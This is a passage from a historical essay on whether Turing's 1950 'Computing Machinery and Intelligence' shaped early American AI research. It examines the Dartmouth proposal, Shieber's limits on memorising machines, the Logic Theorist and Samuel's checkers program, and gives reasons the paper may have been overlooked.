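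This is a fair summary, but it loses some details. Turing had written "about fifty years", and he had offered a criterion rather than a definition. Shannon and McCarthy used "criterion" and "definition" interchangeably. They also left out the man and the woman in the imitation game, the five minutes of questioning and the 70 per cent threshold. Someone who had not read the paper could have written the passage, but the visit and the 1953 citation make it very likely that Shannon had read it.

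McCarthy's case is less clear, since either editor could have drafted the passage. Their objection to Turing's definition involves a machine that looks up its answers in a "dictionary", a word Shannon had already used for such machines in his 1953 survey. This suggests that Shannon wrote at least that part. But McCarthy presumably read the preface he signed, and so knew by 1956 that Turing expected people to program ordinary computers to pass for human beings, the idea McCarthy later said he had to reach independently.

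The preface doesn't show that this later memory was wrong. Editors usually write a preface after they have collected the papers, so McCarthy could have learned of Turing's forecast after his summer at IBM in 1955. But he could also have learned of it in 1953, when he and Shannon were planning the volume, and no document shows whether he learned of it before or after that summer.

### A machine that looks up its answers

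Shannon and McCarthy objected that a machine could satisfy Turing's definition without thinking. Its designers would write down in advance a suitable reply to anything the questioner might say at any point in any possible conversation, and the machine would only have to look up the right entry. Few people would call this thinking. Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a better definition would have to consider *how* a machine arrives at its answers, just as we distinguish a student who solves a problem from one who has memorised the solution.

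The method works for very simple games, and in 1953 Shannon gave tic-tac-toe as an example. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so the dictionary needs at most 3⁹, or 19,683, entries. He ruled the method out for harder games because of the "extravagant memory requirements".

Conversation allows far more possibilities. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses round figures of 200 words a minute and five bits of information per word, which is equivalent to choosing each word from 32 equally likely options. There are so few because grammar and sense rule out most of the dictionary. A five-minute conversation would then contain 1,000 words, so there are 32¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵, possible conversations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

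In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made famous the objection that a machine could pass Turing's test without being intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores the replies his fictional Aunt Bertha would give in any conversation of up to an hour. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber agreed that such a machine is conceivable, so passing the test cannot *logically* guarantee intelligence. He compared the machine to the teleprinter in Turing's game, because both transmit someone else's intelligence without having any themselves.

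*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) instead considers how long a conversation any physically possible machine could memorise. At the rate above, people exchange about 16.7 binary digits a second. If the machine can store *N* binary digits and each possible conversation takes up at least one, the longest conversation it can memorise lasts at most (log₂ *N*)/16.7 seconds.

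Shieber chose a very generous *N* by imagining a store as large as the universe, with one binary digit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. That comes to roughly 5 × 10¹⁸³ binary digits. The base-two logarithm of this number is about 610, so the machine would run out of replies after 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of entries needed by about 100,000.

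Even a limit of 37 seconds is too long, because a reply stored billions of light-years away could not reach the questioner in time. When Shieber allowed for the speed of light, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. It fell to less than six seconds when he assumed a more realistic store, a ball of memory one mile in radius holding a million million binary digits per cubic centimetre.

Shieber based these figures on speech, but Turing's players type. At 40 words a minute, a fifth of the speaking rate, the one-mile store would last about 28 seconds. This is still far short of Turing's five minutes, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. In a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber put the limit at "no more than a few seconds" and said that he had assumed nothing beyond the laws of physics. But the laws of physics alone give his 27 seconds. A limit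 of a few seconds also requires an assumption about how densely people can store information.

Shieber's reply defeats the objection that a real machine might pass the test by memorising. Anything that can hold a sensible five-minute conversation on whatever the questioner likes must be working out at least some of its replies. But Shieber acknowledged in 2007 that defeating this objection does not prove that whatever passes is intelligent, because some other objection might succeed.

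Shannon and McCarthy's objection works against a definition of thinking even if the machine it describes is too large to fit in the universe. If they had treated Turing's proposal only as a criterion, the objection would have been much weaker, and Shannon's remark about memory requirements would have largely answered it.

### Missing citations

These letters and articles don't show whether Minsky, Rochester, Newell or Simon knew Turing's paper. Minsky contributed a paper to *Automata Studies*, so he probably saw Turing's definition in its preface by 1956, if not earlier. Rochester designed computers for IBM and may well have seen the 1953 *Proceedings*, though that is a guess. Any of the four could also have heard of the paper from a visitor. MacKay, who moved in the same British circles as Turing, visited more than 120 American laboratories in 1951 and spent half the year with Warren McCulloch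 in Chicago, according to Mendon-Plasek. It is not known how often Turing came up in conversation on these visits.

The absence of a reference to *Mind* in the founders' early articles does not prove that they hadn't read Turing's paper, because writers could draw on work they did not cite. For example, *Automatic Digital Calculators*, a 1953 textbook by the British computer builders Andrew and Kathleen Booth, ends with a discussion of "machine learning". It describes a program that learns which shops stock which items and another that acquires conditioned reflexes through encouragement and punishment. Mendon-Plasek thinks the Booths took both examples from Oettinger, whom they did not credit.

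The more likely an author was to cite a work he knew, the more strongly a missing citation suggests that he did not know it. Suppose we start with an even chance that an article's author knew Turing's paper. If authors who knew the paper would cite it in one such article out of five, the absence of a citation lowers that chance to 44 per cent. If they would cite it in nine out of ten, the chance falls to 9 per cent.

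Someone writing a short technical paper on neural nets or describing a new program had little reason to bring up a philosophical argument about whether machines can think, so the lack of a citation to Turing's paper is weak evidence that the writer didn't know it. If Shannon had left the paper out of his survey, there would have been more reason to doubt that he knew it, though he might have read it and thought it not worth citing.

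## What the early American research shared with Turing's paper

Shannon cited Turing's paper in October 1953, but the Dartmouth proposal, which he wrote with three colleagues less than two years later, does not mention it. Turing's name appears in the proposal only in the phrase "the theory of Turing machines", a subject on which Shannon and McCarthy had both worked. Rochester, the only one of the four to list references, cited a book by the psychologist Kenneth Craik, a talk by Karl Lashley at the Hixon Symposium and Donald Hebb's book on how the brain learns.

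Shannon knew of Turing's paper and still didn't cite it, so the missing citation proves very little. But the ideas in the proposal, and the programs that Americans were writing at the time, might resemble the paper closely enough to suggest that someone had used it.

### The proposal beside the paper

The four proposers listed seven aspects of "the artificial intelligence problem". Turing had written about most of them in 1950.

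| Topic | What the four wrote in 1955 | Nearest match in Turing's 1950 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic computers | Writing good programs is harder than building large enough machines | The problem is "mainly one of programming" |
| Language | Much of thought may consist of handling words by rules of reasoning and conjecture | A machine with a built-in system of logic, or one that learns English |
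| Neuron nets | How could simulated nerve cells form concepts? | None, though he discussed such networks in his unpublished 1948 report |
| Size of a calculation | Trying every answer is inefficient, so researchers need a measure of efficiency | Estimates of storage and labour, but no general measure |
| Self-improvement | A truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself | A machine that changes some of its own rules as it learns |
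| Abstractions | How could a machine form them from what it senses? | Almost nothing |
| Randomness | Creative thinking may be competent thinking plus some guided randomness | A random element in a learning machine |

The first topic in the Dartmouth proposal is the closest match to Turing's paper. The proposal says that if any machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate that machine, and that the main obstacle is "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Turing had also put these two claims together, but neither had to come from his 1950 paper. Shannon and McCarthy knew about universality from his 1936 paper, and Rochester, who had helped to design the IBM 701, already knew that programming was hard.

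Rochester's research plan comes closest to a subject that Turing had discussed at length, Lady Lovelace's objection that a machine cannot originate anything. Rochester complained that a programmer expects a computer to follow its rules "slavishly" and without originality, and he wanted to make one that solved problems with originality. He wrote that he had worked on this on and off for about five years, but he mentioned neither Lovelace nor Turing's reply to her. His missing citation is slightly more significant than the others', because he cited other authors on related points and Turing's reply would have suited his purpose.

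Rochester and Turing both recommended randomness, but for different reasons. Turing thought that an orderly search might spend a long time in a stretch with no answers. Rochester argued that scientists who choose at random can all work on a problem at once without much duplication, while dividing the work systematically would require impossibly detailed communication. He also thought randomness would help a machine overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". He compared his approach to the Monte Carlo method, in which a mathematician has a computer run thousands of random trials to get a rough answer. Rochester gave none of Turing's reasons, which suggests that he did not take the idea from Turing.

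Minsky and McCarthy both wrote about trial and error. Minsky described a machine that a trainer could teach by marking its behaviour as a success or a failure. He warned that unless the machine could form abstractions, it would get through a complicated environment only by "painfully slow steps". He wanted it to build a model of its surroundings and try out actions in the model before acting. McCarthy thought trial and error had to work at a higher level, on conjectures expressed in a language, and he planned to design an artificial language for this. The language would let a computer refer to itself and describe its own progress on a problem, as a speaker of English can.

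Turing had made a similar move from rewards and punishments to a symbolic language, because a teacher using rewards and punishments alone could pass on information only slowly. McCarthy was concerned instead that existing logical languages could not express what English can. Minsky had been working on trial-and-error learning since he built his machine of simulated nerve cells, so he knew its limits from his own work.

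### Describing intelligence or teaching it

The proposers' central conjecture was that people can describe every feature of intelligence "so precisely" that a machine can simulate it. Gonçalves contrasts this with Turing's postwar view. On his reading, the founders saw machine intelligence as an extension of the 1936 Turing machine, which follows a fixed table of instructions, whereas Turing expected machines to learn most of their behaviour from experience.

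The contrast is real but overstated, because Turing's plan is one way of acting on the conjecture. The conjecture covers "every aspect of learning", and a programmer who writes a child machine has to describe precisely how it learns. Turing did some of this himself when he explained how a machine would infer that it should start its homework. The four also addressed learning. Minsky proposed a trainable machine, and Shannon planned to start with a simple brain model in a simple environment and make both more complex by stages, much as a child's world expands.

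Turing's paper and the Dartmouth proposal differed over what to describe. Turing wanted to describe the learner and leave most of its later knowledge to its education. He had reason to doubt that anyone could find the rules of an adult mind by watching it, since he thought nobody could work out even his small Manchester program from its replies. The Dartmouth proposal was more optimistic about breaking intelligence into parts. It proposed studying language, abstraction and its other topics one at a time and looking for a program for each. A reader fully persuaded by Turing would probably not have begun that way, but one who admired his paper and disagreed with its last section might have.

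### The founders' definition of their problem

Gonçalves's main evidence that Turing influenced the founders of AI is McCarthy's definition of the artificial intelligence problem. In *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem*, McCarthy (1956) described it as making a machine act in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Gonçalves thinks the founders followed Turing closely here, and that what Shannon and McCarthy called "the Turing definition of thinking" gave AI its goal.

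Gonçalves dates the sentence to the 1955 proposal, as does Cordeschi (2007) in *AI Turns Fifty*. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the sentence comes from a mailing list attached to the end of some copies of the proposal, and the list includes people who had already "participated in or visited" the Dartmouth project. The Computer History Museum catalogues the list separately, as a memorandum from 1956. Solomonoff notes that the definition is missing from her husband's copy of the proposal, and that McCarthy sent him a list of 47 people after the workshop, the same number as on the attached list.

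The later date makes it more plausible that Turing influenced the wording. By the end of the summer of 1956 McCarthy had very probably signed the preface to *Automata Studies*, which discusses Turing's criterion, so he knew of a behavioural test for thinking when he wrote the definition. But the later date also makes the definition much weaker evidence about how AI began, because by then McCarthy had taken up programming a year earlier, the Logic Theorist already existed, and the workshop was over.

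McCarthy's definition also differs from the imitation game. It involves no interrogator, conversation or human rival, and a program could satisfy it by doing one task well, such as playing chess. McCarthy also relied on what people *would call* intelligent, which is close to the appeal to ordinary usage that Turing had refused to make. At most, he took from Turing the principle of judging a machine by what it does.

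That principle was available elsewhere. Cordeschi points out that Oettinger had given a similar definition in his 1952 article on learning programs, which described machines performing functions that, in living things, people consider "the result of intelligent behavior". Oettinger had read Turing, so Turing's ideas could have reached the founders through him. In March 1955, five months before the date on the proposal, he and Rochester spoke at a symposium in the United States on machines that simulate the brain, and Minsky was an invited discussant. Oettinger argued there that engineers should imitate what the brain does, not how it is made, just as people learned to fly without copying birds.

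So two of the four proposers had heard a reader of Turing's paper defend a view much like Turing's. The meeting was a well-documented opportunity for them to encounter his ideas, whereas we can only guess what colleagues at Harvard might have discussed. Cordeschi does not report anyone at the symposium mentioning the paper itself. The participants did discuss whether Gödel's results limit a computer's creativity, but mathematicians could raise that question without having read Turing.

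Gonçalves also cites a 2013 interview in which Minsky explained the Turing test in words close to the old definition. He considers this material evidence that the test and the definition are connected. The interview shows that Minsky saw a likeness 57 years after the workshop, when everyone in the field had heard of the test, but it cannot show where McCarthy got his wording.

### The Logic Theorist

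In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy recalled that only two groups came to the workshop with results from programs. Newell, Simon and Shaw had the Logic Theorist, and Samuel had his checkers player. If Turing's paper had guided early American work, its influence would most likely appear in these programs.

The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, by working backwards from the theorem towards the axioms. Its simplest method was substitution. For example, replacing *p* with "not *p*" in the axiom "if *p* or *p*, then *p*" gives "if not *p* or not *p*, then not *p*". In *Principia*, "not *p* or not *p*" means "if *p*, then not *p*", so the program has proved that if *p* implies its own negation, *p* is false.

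Few theorems can be proved by substitution alone. When substitution failed, the program could look for a known statement of the form "if A, then B" in which B matched the theorem, and then try to prove A instead. Each new problem might lead to others, so the possible lines of proof branched like a tree. Haigh explains in *Conjoined Twins* that the program used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches before the tree grew too large. It also used the results of each step to choose the next.

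In 1950, Turing discussed how a logical machine should choose among inferences. The Logic Theorist was a working answer to that problem. However, anyone who tries to program a computer to prove theorems soon runs into it. Newell had also studied rules of thumb with Polya, and he and Simon had already thought about using them in chess.

Turing's purposes also differed from Newell and Simon's. Turing wanted his logical machine to use logic to understand its teacher and act on what it learned, whereas Newell and Simon supplied the Logic Theorist's rules themselves and gave it textbook exercises. They also wanted their programs to explain how people think. By Cordeschi's account, Simon later distinguished this aim from building a machine that imitates people only when that is the most efficient way to do a job. The imitation game lets a machine produce its answers by any method, but a program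 that reached the right answer by an inhuman method would have failed at what interested Newell and Simon most.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program was closer to Turing's idea of a machine that learns. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes the version he had running on an IBM 704 by 1959. Samuel calculated that exploring every possible game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached on features such as which side had more pieces, counting three ordinary pieces as equal to two kings.

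The program then worked back from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of +100 or −20, and the replies to another lead to +7 or +3. The first move could lead to +100, but a competent opponent would choose the reply that leads to −20, so the program chooses the second move, whose worst score is +3.

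Samuel made the program learn in two ways. In the simpler one, it stored positions from earlier games with the scores it had calculated for them. If it looked three moves ahead and found a stored position, that position's score already took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Over time it could look further ahead without calculating more. In the other, it chose which features to count in its scores and adjusted their weights. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter, but not how important they were or whether they were good or bad. After eight or ten hours of play, it played checkers better than Samuel did.

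That result supports Turing's reply to Lady Lovelace better than any evidence he had in 1950. Samuel had ordered the machine to do everything it did, yet it played better than he could. Samuel also shared Turing's practical reason for wanting machines to learn, which was that specifying a method "in minute and exact detail" was slow and expensive. He hoped that learning would eventually save much of this work.

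Samuel avoided anything as general as Turing's child machine. He distinguished between training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which might lead to a general learner, and designing a program to learn one particular thing. He chose the second approach because it was practical, although the programmer had to start again for each new task. Turing had left open whether to begin with an abstract game or with English, and Samuel chose a game for convenience. He used checkers because its rules were definite and simple and many people could judge the play.

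Unlike the Dartmouth proposers, Samuel cited Turing on a point of substance. He made his program look further ahead when a capture was pending, so that it would evaluate only "dead positions, as defined by Turing", and not score a position in the middle of an exchange. The *Mind* paper contains no such definition. The likely source is a chapter on computers and games that, according to the Bodleian Library, Turing wrote with Christopher Strachey and another colleague for the 1953 book *Faster than Thought*. By 1959, then, Samuel had drawn on Turing's work on game programming rather than his case for machine thinking.

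### From Turing to Strachey to Samuel

Strachey may also have been an earlier link between Turing and Samuel. While a schoolmaster at Harrow, he wrote a program for draughts (checkers) in his spare time. Bodleian Archives & Manuscripts' *Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), 1950-1951* dates the program to February 1951 and its first trial, at the National Physical Laboratory, to 30 July. The trial used the cut-down version of the computer Turing had designed there.

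Strachey and Turing were certainly in contact. Strachey wrote to Turing on 15 May 1951, immediately after hearing him on the radio. *Strachey's letter to A.M. Turing, 1951* covers thinking machines in general as well as changes to the draughts program. According to History of Information's *"Game of Draughts," One of the Earliest Computer Games*, Strachey had been a student with Turing and asked him for the manual to the Manchester computer, which had a much larger memory. By about October he had rewritten the program for it.

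But the letter came almost three months after Strachey had devised the program, so it cannot show where he got the idea. PrivacyTools' *Checkers (1952 video game)*, an encyclopedia entry and not a strong source, credits the idea to an article about chess and noughts and crosses. Strachey could also have read *Mind*, but his interest in draughts can be explained without it.

The evidence for the second link comes from Samuel, who called his basic program "quite similar" to the one Strachey described in 1952. He therefore knew Strachey's work by 1959, but he did not say that he had copied it. According to Cordeschi, Samuel's first checkers program ran on the IBM 701 in 1952, so he may have noticed the similarity only afterwards. He credited the general method to Shannon's chess article, which appeared in March 1950, seven months before Turing's paper.

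Samuel could also have come across Turing's work in the October 1953 issue of the *Proceedings*, in which Shannon described Strachey's program and cited Turing. Samuel wrote the opening article in that issue, so he probably looked at the rest of it. But he would have learned from the citation only that the *Mind* paper existed.

Both links therefore have some support. Ideas about programming games probably passed from Manchester to IBM, but there is no evidence that Turing's argument in *Mind* did too.

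### A new name for work already under way

Haigh explains the resemblance differently in his history of the field. He describes AI as a brand that a few researchers at elite institutions used to connect their work with a grand goal and to win support for it. Under that name they gathered research that had already begun, including automata theory and neural networks. In Haigh's account, the arrival of programmable computers that could handle symbols brought this research together, along with Newell and Simon's belief that reasoning is a kind of search.

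Rochester, one of the founders, spent part of the early 1950s programming the IBM 701 to simulate nerve cells. He wanted to test Hebb's theory that cells which are active together form lasting groups. Cordeschi reports that the groups failed to form. Rochester then tried a revised theory on a network of 63 simulated cells, each connected to about eight others, and got better results. Turing had recommended the same approach to Ashby in 1946, advising him to simulate a brain on a computer instead of building a special machine. But Rochester had helped to design the 701 and had taken his theory from Hebb, so it is hard to see what he would have needed from Turing.

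In *Animo nullius*, Penn traces early American theories of AI to models of social behaviour and to postwar corporate and military funding. This account fits Newell and Simon especially well, since they came to AI through air-defence exercises and the study of organisations.

Haigh's account doesn't rule out Turing's influence on the founders, however. Haigh contrasts them with Edmund Berkeley, who thought that every computer was already a thinking machine. The founders reserved the word "thinking" for things that computers could not yet do, such as learning, forming concepts and using language. Turing had done the same, and he expected thinking machines to take another fifty years. The founders could have reached this view by reading him, or by using computers and noticing how little they could do.

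Several people could have separately reached the ideas of learning, randomness, universality and judging by behaviour in the 1950s, so their presence in both Turing's paper and the early American research is weak evidence of influence. The imitation game is stronger evidence because it is peculiar to Turing. When Oettinger applied a restricted version of it to his shopping program, he could only have got the idea from Turing. The Dartmouth proposal, the Logic Theorist and the checkers program contain nothing so distinctive. Their similarities to Turing's paper are compatible with influence, but are about what one would expect without it.

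### What would have to be done

McCarthy thought that Turing's 1950 paper had not started the research. In *From Here to Human-Level AI* (2007), he wrote that Turing's 1947 lecture was apparently the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence. He thought the 1950 paper had developed the idea as a goal but "did not say what would have to be done" to achieve it. He wrote that Newell and Simon were the first to start programming computers for general intelligence, in 1954.

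Taken literally, the remark is wrong, because Turing's last section contains a plan to program the child machine and then teach it, though he had hardly begun to carry it out.

McCarthy's standard was more demanding. He believed a program with human-level intelligence must cope when nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. His example was an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. To mark these answers, a machine would need an open-ended stock of common sense. Turing's imaginary machine shows some common sense when it defends its sonnet, but Turing did not explain how to give a machine such knowledge. By this standard McCarthy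 was right, although Newell and Simon did not meet it either, and McCarthy thought their idea of what was needed had been inadequate too.

The remark is surprising given McCarthy's own research. In 1959 he had proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would hold its rules of thumb as statements, so that people could improve it by giving it advice. He admitted that in almost forty years neither he nor anyone else had managed to start on that part of the problem. Turing's homework machine, which acted on what its teacher told it, was an early version of the same idea, and some of its rules for choosing among inferences might also have come from the teacher. Anyone who had spent decades on the Advice Taker and remembered Turing's last section well should have recognised the similarity, so McCarthy's remark suggests that this section had made little impression on him, whenever he first read it.

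## Why the paper could have been overlooked

In Kyoto, McCarthy blamed the publication of Turing's paper in a philosophy journal and said it did not become well known until an American anthology reprinted it in 1956. There are at least four other explanations: computers were scarce, Americans had plenty of other things to read about thinking machines, Turing turned to biology and died young, and he offered no working program to back up his argument. Most of these better explain why a reader would have done nothing with the paper than why the founders would not have read it.

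### A British philosophy journal

An engineer had little reason to read *Mind*. According to The Mind Association, which oversees it, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had edited the journal since 1947, and the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore for the 26 years before that. It was still presented as a review of psychology and philosophy, but it had carried little scientific psychology for decades. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, describes it as "a small periodical read almost exclusively by academic philosophers". Even now, the computer-science bibliography dblp treats *Mind* as mainly outside its scope and lists only the 1950 volume.

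Turing had not published in a philosophy journal before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him traces the paper to his discussions with Polanyi and adds that Ryle sympathised with his point of view. It still describes the choice of journal as curious, because Turing was a mathematician and "not really a philosopher at all".

A journal can have few readers and still be prominent. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy*, name *Mind*, the *Philosophical Review* and the *Journal of Philosophy* as the three most influential philosophy journals in the English-speaking world from the 1930s to the 1950s. They call this a presumption and support it by citing the prominence of the journals' authors and editors and reports of the journals' reputation at the time. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, calls *Mind* the leading journal of the three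 and Turing's paper an "instant classic".

An American philosopher could therefore easily have come across the paper, but none of the founders was a philosopher by profession. Simon came closest, having published an article on causation in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1952. He may well have looked at *Mind* too, though there is no evidence that he did.

American researchers probably would not have missed Turing's paper just because *Mind* was a British journal. Shannon's chess article of March 1950 was also published in Britain, in a physics journal called the *Philosophical Magazine*, yet Samuel at IBM and Newell and his partners all knew it.

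Dennett called the paper an "instant classic", which may be true among philosophers, since Mays had published a detailed reply by 1952. The New Atlantis also claims that people recognised the paper as a landmark "almost instantly", but its evidence is the 1956 reprint, which came more than five years after the paper was published.

Of the five explanations, only the paper's publication in that journal directly accounts for someone not having read it. It is also the only explanation that a founder himself gave, although he did so 38 years after the paper came out. It is convincing for an engineer or mathematician who relied on the journals of his own field. It is less convincing after October 1953, when two articles in the *Proceedings of the Institute of Radio Engineers* cited the paper, and even less so for anyone who talked regularly to Shannon or Oettinger.

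### Few computers to program

Dennett describes Turing in 1950 as "one of a handful of people" with any experience of programming. Almost no one else who read the paper could use the kind of machine it described. By contrast, researchers could study automata with only pencil and paper, and two students, Minsky and Edmonds, built a small network of artificial nerve cells.

Access to a computer seems to have influenced what people worked on more than reading Turing did. Oettinger read the paper at Cambridge, where he could use EDSAC, and soon wrote programs that learned. Rochester, who may never have seen the paper, had the IBM 701 and programmed it to simulate nerve cells. McCarthy had no computer and worked on automata, then changed direction the summer IBM taught him to program. Three people are too few to prove anything, but this is the pattern we would expect if the shortage of computers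 mattered.

However, researchers could begin without a computer. Shannon designed his chess program without running it, Turing tried out his ideas in 1948 with paper machines, and Simon first ran the Logic Theorist with his family and students acting as its parts. The last example is weaker because Newell and Simon already knew computers well and were rehearsing a program they expected to run on a machine available to them at RAND, which they did within months.

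The scarcity of computers explains, at most, why a reader in 1951 might have found Turing's proposal interesting but put it aside, since it did not stop anyone from reading a journal. McCarthy's account of his summer at IBM supports this explanation in his case, if he had read the paper by then, but for the others it is a guess.

### Plenty to read at home

Americans interested in thinking machines already had work on the subject at home. McCulloch and Pitts had published their theory of nerve cells as switches in 1943, and Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in 1948. From 1946 to 1953 the Macy Foundation, an American charity, paid for a series of conferences on cybernetics. *Conjoined Twins*, Haigh's history of early AI, lists the relationship of brains to computers and the ability of machines to learn among the conferences' central topics. Von Neumann belonged to the same circle. While writing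 his 1945 report on the stored-program computer, he was also discussing founding a "Teleological Society" to explore the idea that organisms and machines are essentially equivalent. The society was never founded, but its supporters relaunched the idea as cybernetics.

Berkeley's *Giant Brains* reached a wider public. Berkeley, a former insurance executive and the most active member of the new Association for Computing Machinery, predicted that computers would translate languages, recognise speech and provide psychological therapy. He also told readers how to build Simon, a small machine with two light bulbs, some relays and two homemade paper-tape readers. Simon already met his definition of a thinking machine. Someone who accepted that definition would have had little use for Turing's paper, because the question Turing was trying to replace would have seemed settled.

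Shannon's chess article came much closer to Turing's case for programming. Shannon explained how a general-purpose computer could score positions, mainly by the value of the pieces, and look ahead to choose the move that led to the best score. He chose chess as a first step towards harder problems and thought similar methods might let machines translate languages, make logical deductions or orchestrate a melody. He also suggested that a good chess program would force people either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking. An American could have learned all this seven months before *Mind* published Turing's paper.

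Shannon gave programmers a starting point, which Samuel used, though Shannon did not propose educating a machine like a child or answer philosophical objections.

All this material doesn't convincingly explain why people did not *read* Turing, because someone who reads widely about thinking machines is more likely to hear of another paper on the subject. Some of the American sources even led back to him. McCulloch and Pitts related their networks to Turing machines, and McCulloch had heard about the Manchester arguments from Bogue in 1949.

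The founders could manage without the paper because they had American sources. Simon first encountered computers through Berkeley's book, and Samuel credited Shannon with his basic method. Nobody has traced the other founders' reading as closely.

### Biology and an early death

From 1950 Turing worked on morphogenesis, using a computer to study how chemical reactions might produce the patterns and shapes of living things. He published his theory in 1952. That February the police arrested him for his relationship with a man, and he had to accept hormone injections to avoid prison. He kept working on biology and also took up the foundations of quantum mechanics. In June 1953 he declined to write for *Automata Studies*, and he died a year later.

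Turing had also done little to build a following. Haigh points out in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (Communications of the ACM, 2014) that Turing never built up a laboratory, founded a journal, set up a degree programme or won a major research grant. He did not supervise a large group of doctoral students, and he is not listed among the organisers of the early computing symposia. Haigh was writing about computer science in general, but the same is true of AI, where McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon all had laboratories and students who could spread their ideas.

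Turing kept writing and speaking about machine intelligence after he took up biology, though. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* lists two radio broadcasts, a lecture and an article on computer chess, all later than the *Mind* paper. He gave the lecture to a society in Manchester and the broadcasts on the BBC, so few Americans can have heard them. Only the chess article is known to have helped any of the Americans at Dartmouth, since Samuel apparently took his "dead positions" from it.

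The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that Turing lost much of his influence because he failed to publish and promote work such as his 1948 report. This is more convincing than blaming biology, because the failure began before 1950 and kept his most detailed proposals for machines that learn from reaching Americans. The secrecy of his wartime codebreaking may also have hurt his reputation, since almost nobody in America could have known about it.

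Turing's letter to Shannon shows that his turn to biology kept him from contributing a chapter to the founders' own book. Such a chapter, or a visit to Dartmouth in 1956, might have led people back to his paper in *Mind*, but this is only a guess. His death cannot explain why anyone missed the paper during the three and a half years he lived after its publication.

### An argument without a program

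Turing's main claim in the paper is that computation is enough to explain the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this claim as a hypothesis, or "even a manifesto", that he did not argue for in detail. Turing would not have seen this as a fault, because he wrote in the paper that conjectures are of great importance "since they suggest useful lines of research".

Gonçalves thinks that Turing modelled his replies to objections on Socratic dialogue, as described in Bertrand Russell's history of philosophy, which Turing cited. Russell thought such dialogue could make people's beliefs more consistent but was "quite unavailing when the object is to discover new facts". If Gonçalves is right, Turing knew that his replies could clear away bad arguments but that only research could show whether a machine would think.

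The paper may have been less useful to the founders than to anyone else, because Turing spent most of his effort on people who believed that machines could never think, and the founders already believed that they could. They wanted to know how to build a thinking machine. Of the founders, McCarthy came closest to confirming this explanation when he complained in 2007 that Turing had not said what would have to be done, but that was more than fifty years after the paper appeared.

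The lack of a working program cannot have been decisive by itself. Shannon's chess program was not running either, and the Dartmouth proposal contained no program at all. Shannon did, however, describe his program in enough detail for someone else to write it, whereas Turing only sketched the child machine. Even so, Oettinger had working programs little more than a year after the paper came out and used Turing's game to judge one of them.

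The paper's timing made the problem worse. Gonçalves reports that Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an AI anthology, observed in the early 1960s that the paper had appeared "five years before concrete developments" in intelligent behaviour by machines. Until about 1955, a reader who liked Turing's argument had few results to connect it with.

### What Shannon did with it

The explanations based on access do not apply to Shannon. He had known Turing since the war, visited him in Manchester in 1950, and cited the paper in 1953. It is unclear whether he passed it on.

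In print he certainly did, in the references to his 1953 survey and in the preface to *Automata Studies*.

Shannon had plenty of chances to tell McCarthy and Minsky about the 1950 paper earlier, while they were in his group in 1952, but no known letter or recollection records such a conversation. He may have thought Turing's 1936 paper mattered more, since their work at the time was on automata.

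Shannon's own plans suggest that telling the other founders about Turing's paper might have made little difference. By 1955 he knew Turing's argument and had designed a chess program. Yet for Dartmouth he proposed to work on brain models and to apply information theory to computers and brain models. Shannon knew Turing best of the founders and still did not centre his plans on programming, so there is no reason to assume that the others would have done so after reading the paper.

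### Programmers and the 1936 paper

Turing's earlier paper, "On Computable Numbers" (1936), had a similar reception among people who might seem to have needed it even more. Daylight finds in *Turing's Influence on Programming* that many of the first programmers had not read it, and that some who tried could not follow it. Tony Hoare, who later became one of Britain's best-known computer scientists, struggled with the paper in the early 1950s and then with a textbook on the subject. Peter Naur, a Danish pioneer of programming languages, knew of Turing's work early on but did not study it closely until the 1990s. Late in his career, he asked computer professionals at conferences whether they had heard of the paper, and the vast majority had not. Charles Bachman, an American database pioneer, "did not really know who Alan Turing was" before 1973, the year he won the Turing Award.

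Even experts joked about how hard Turing's work was to understand. The 1953 book *Faster than Thought*, to which Turing contributed his chapter on chess, defined a "Türing Machine" and attributed the mistaken umlaut to "an impression that anything so incomprehensible must be Teutonic".

One of Daylight's examples is less convincing. Grace Hopper, who led early work on programs that translate code for a computer, recalled announcing in 1952 that she could make a computer do anything she could "completely define". Daylight takes this as a sign that she did not know Turing's theory, because Turing had proved that no machine can solve certain well-defined problems. But if Hopper meant that she could program anything she could define step by step, her claim was correct and consistent with Turing's proof.

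Some people did take up the 1936 paper in the 1950s. Martin Davis taught a course on logic in 1950–51 and then programmed ORDVAC, an early computer, which led him to see Turing machines as a model of real computers. The switching theorist Edward Moore made the same connection in print in 1952. In 1954 Saul Gorn and John Carr were looking for a programming notation that would work on any computer, and by 1957 both were relating such work to Turing's universal machine.

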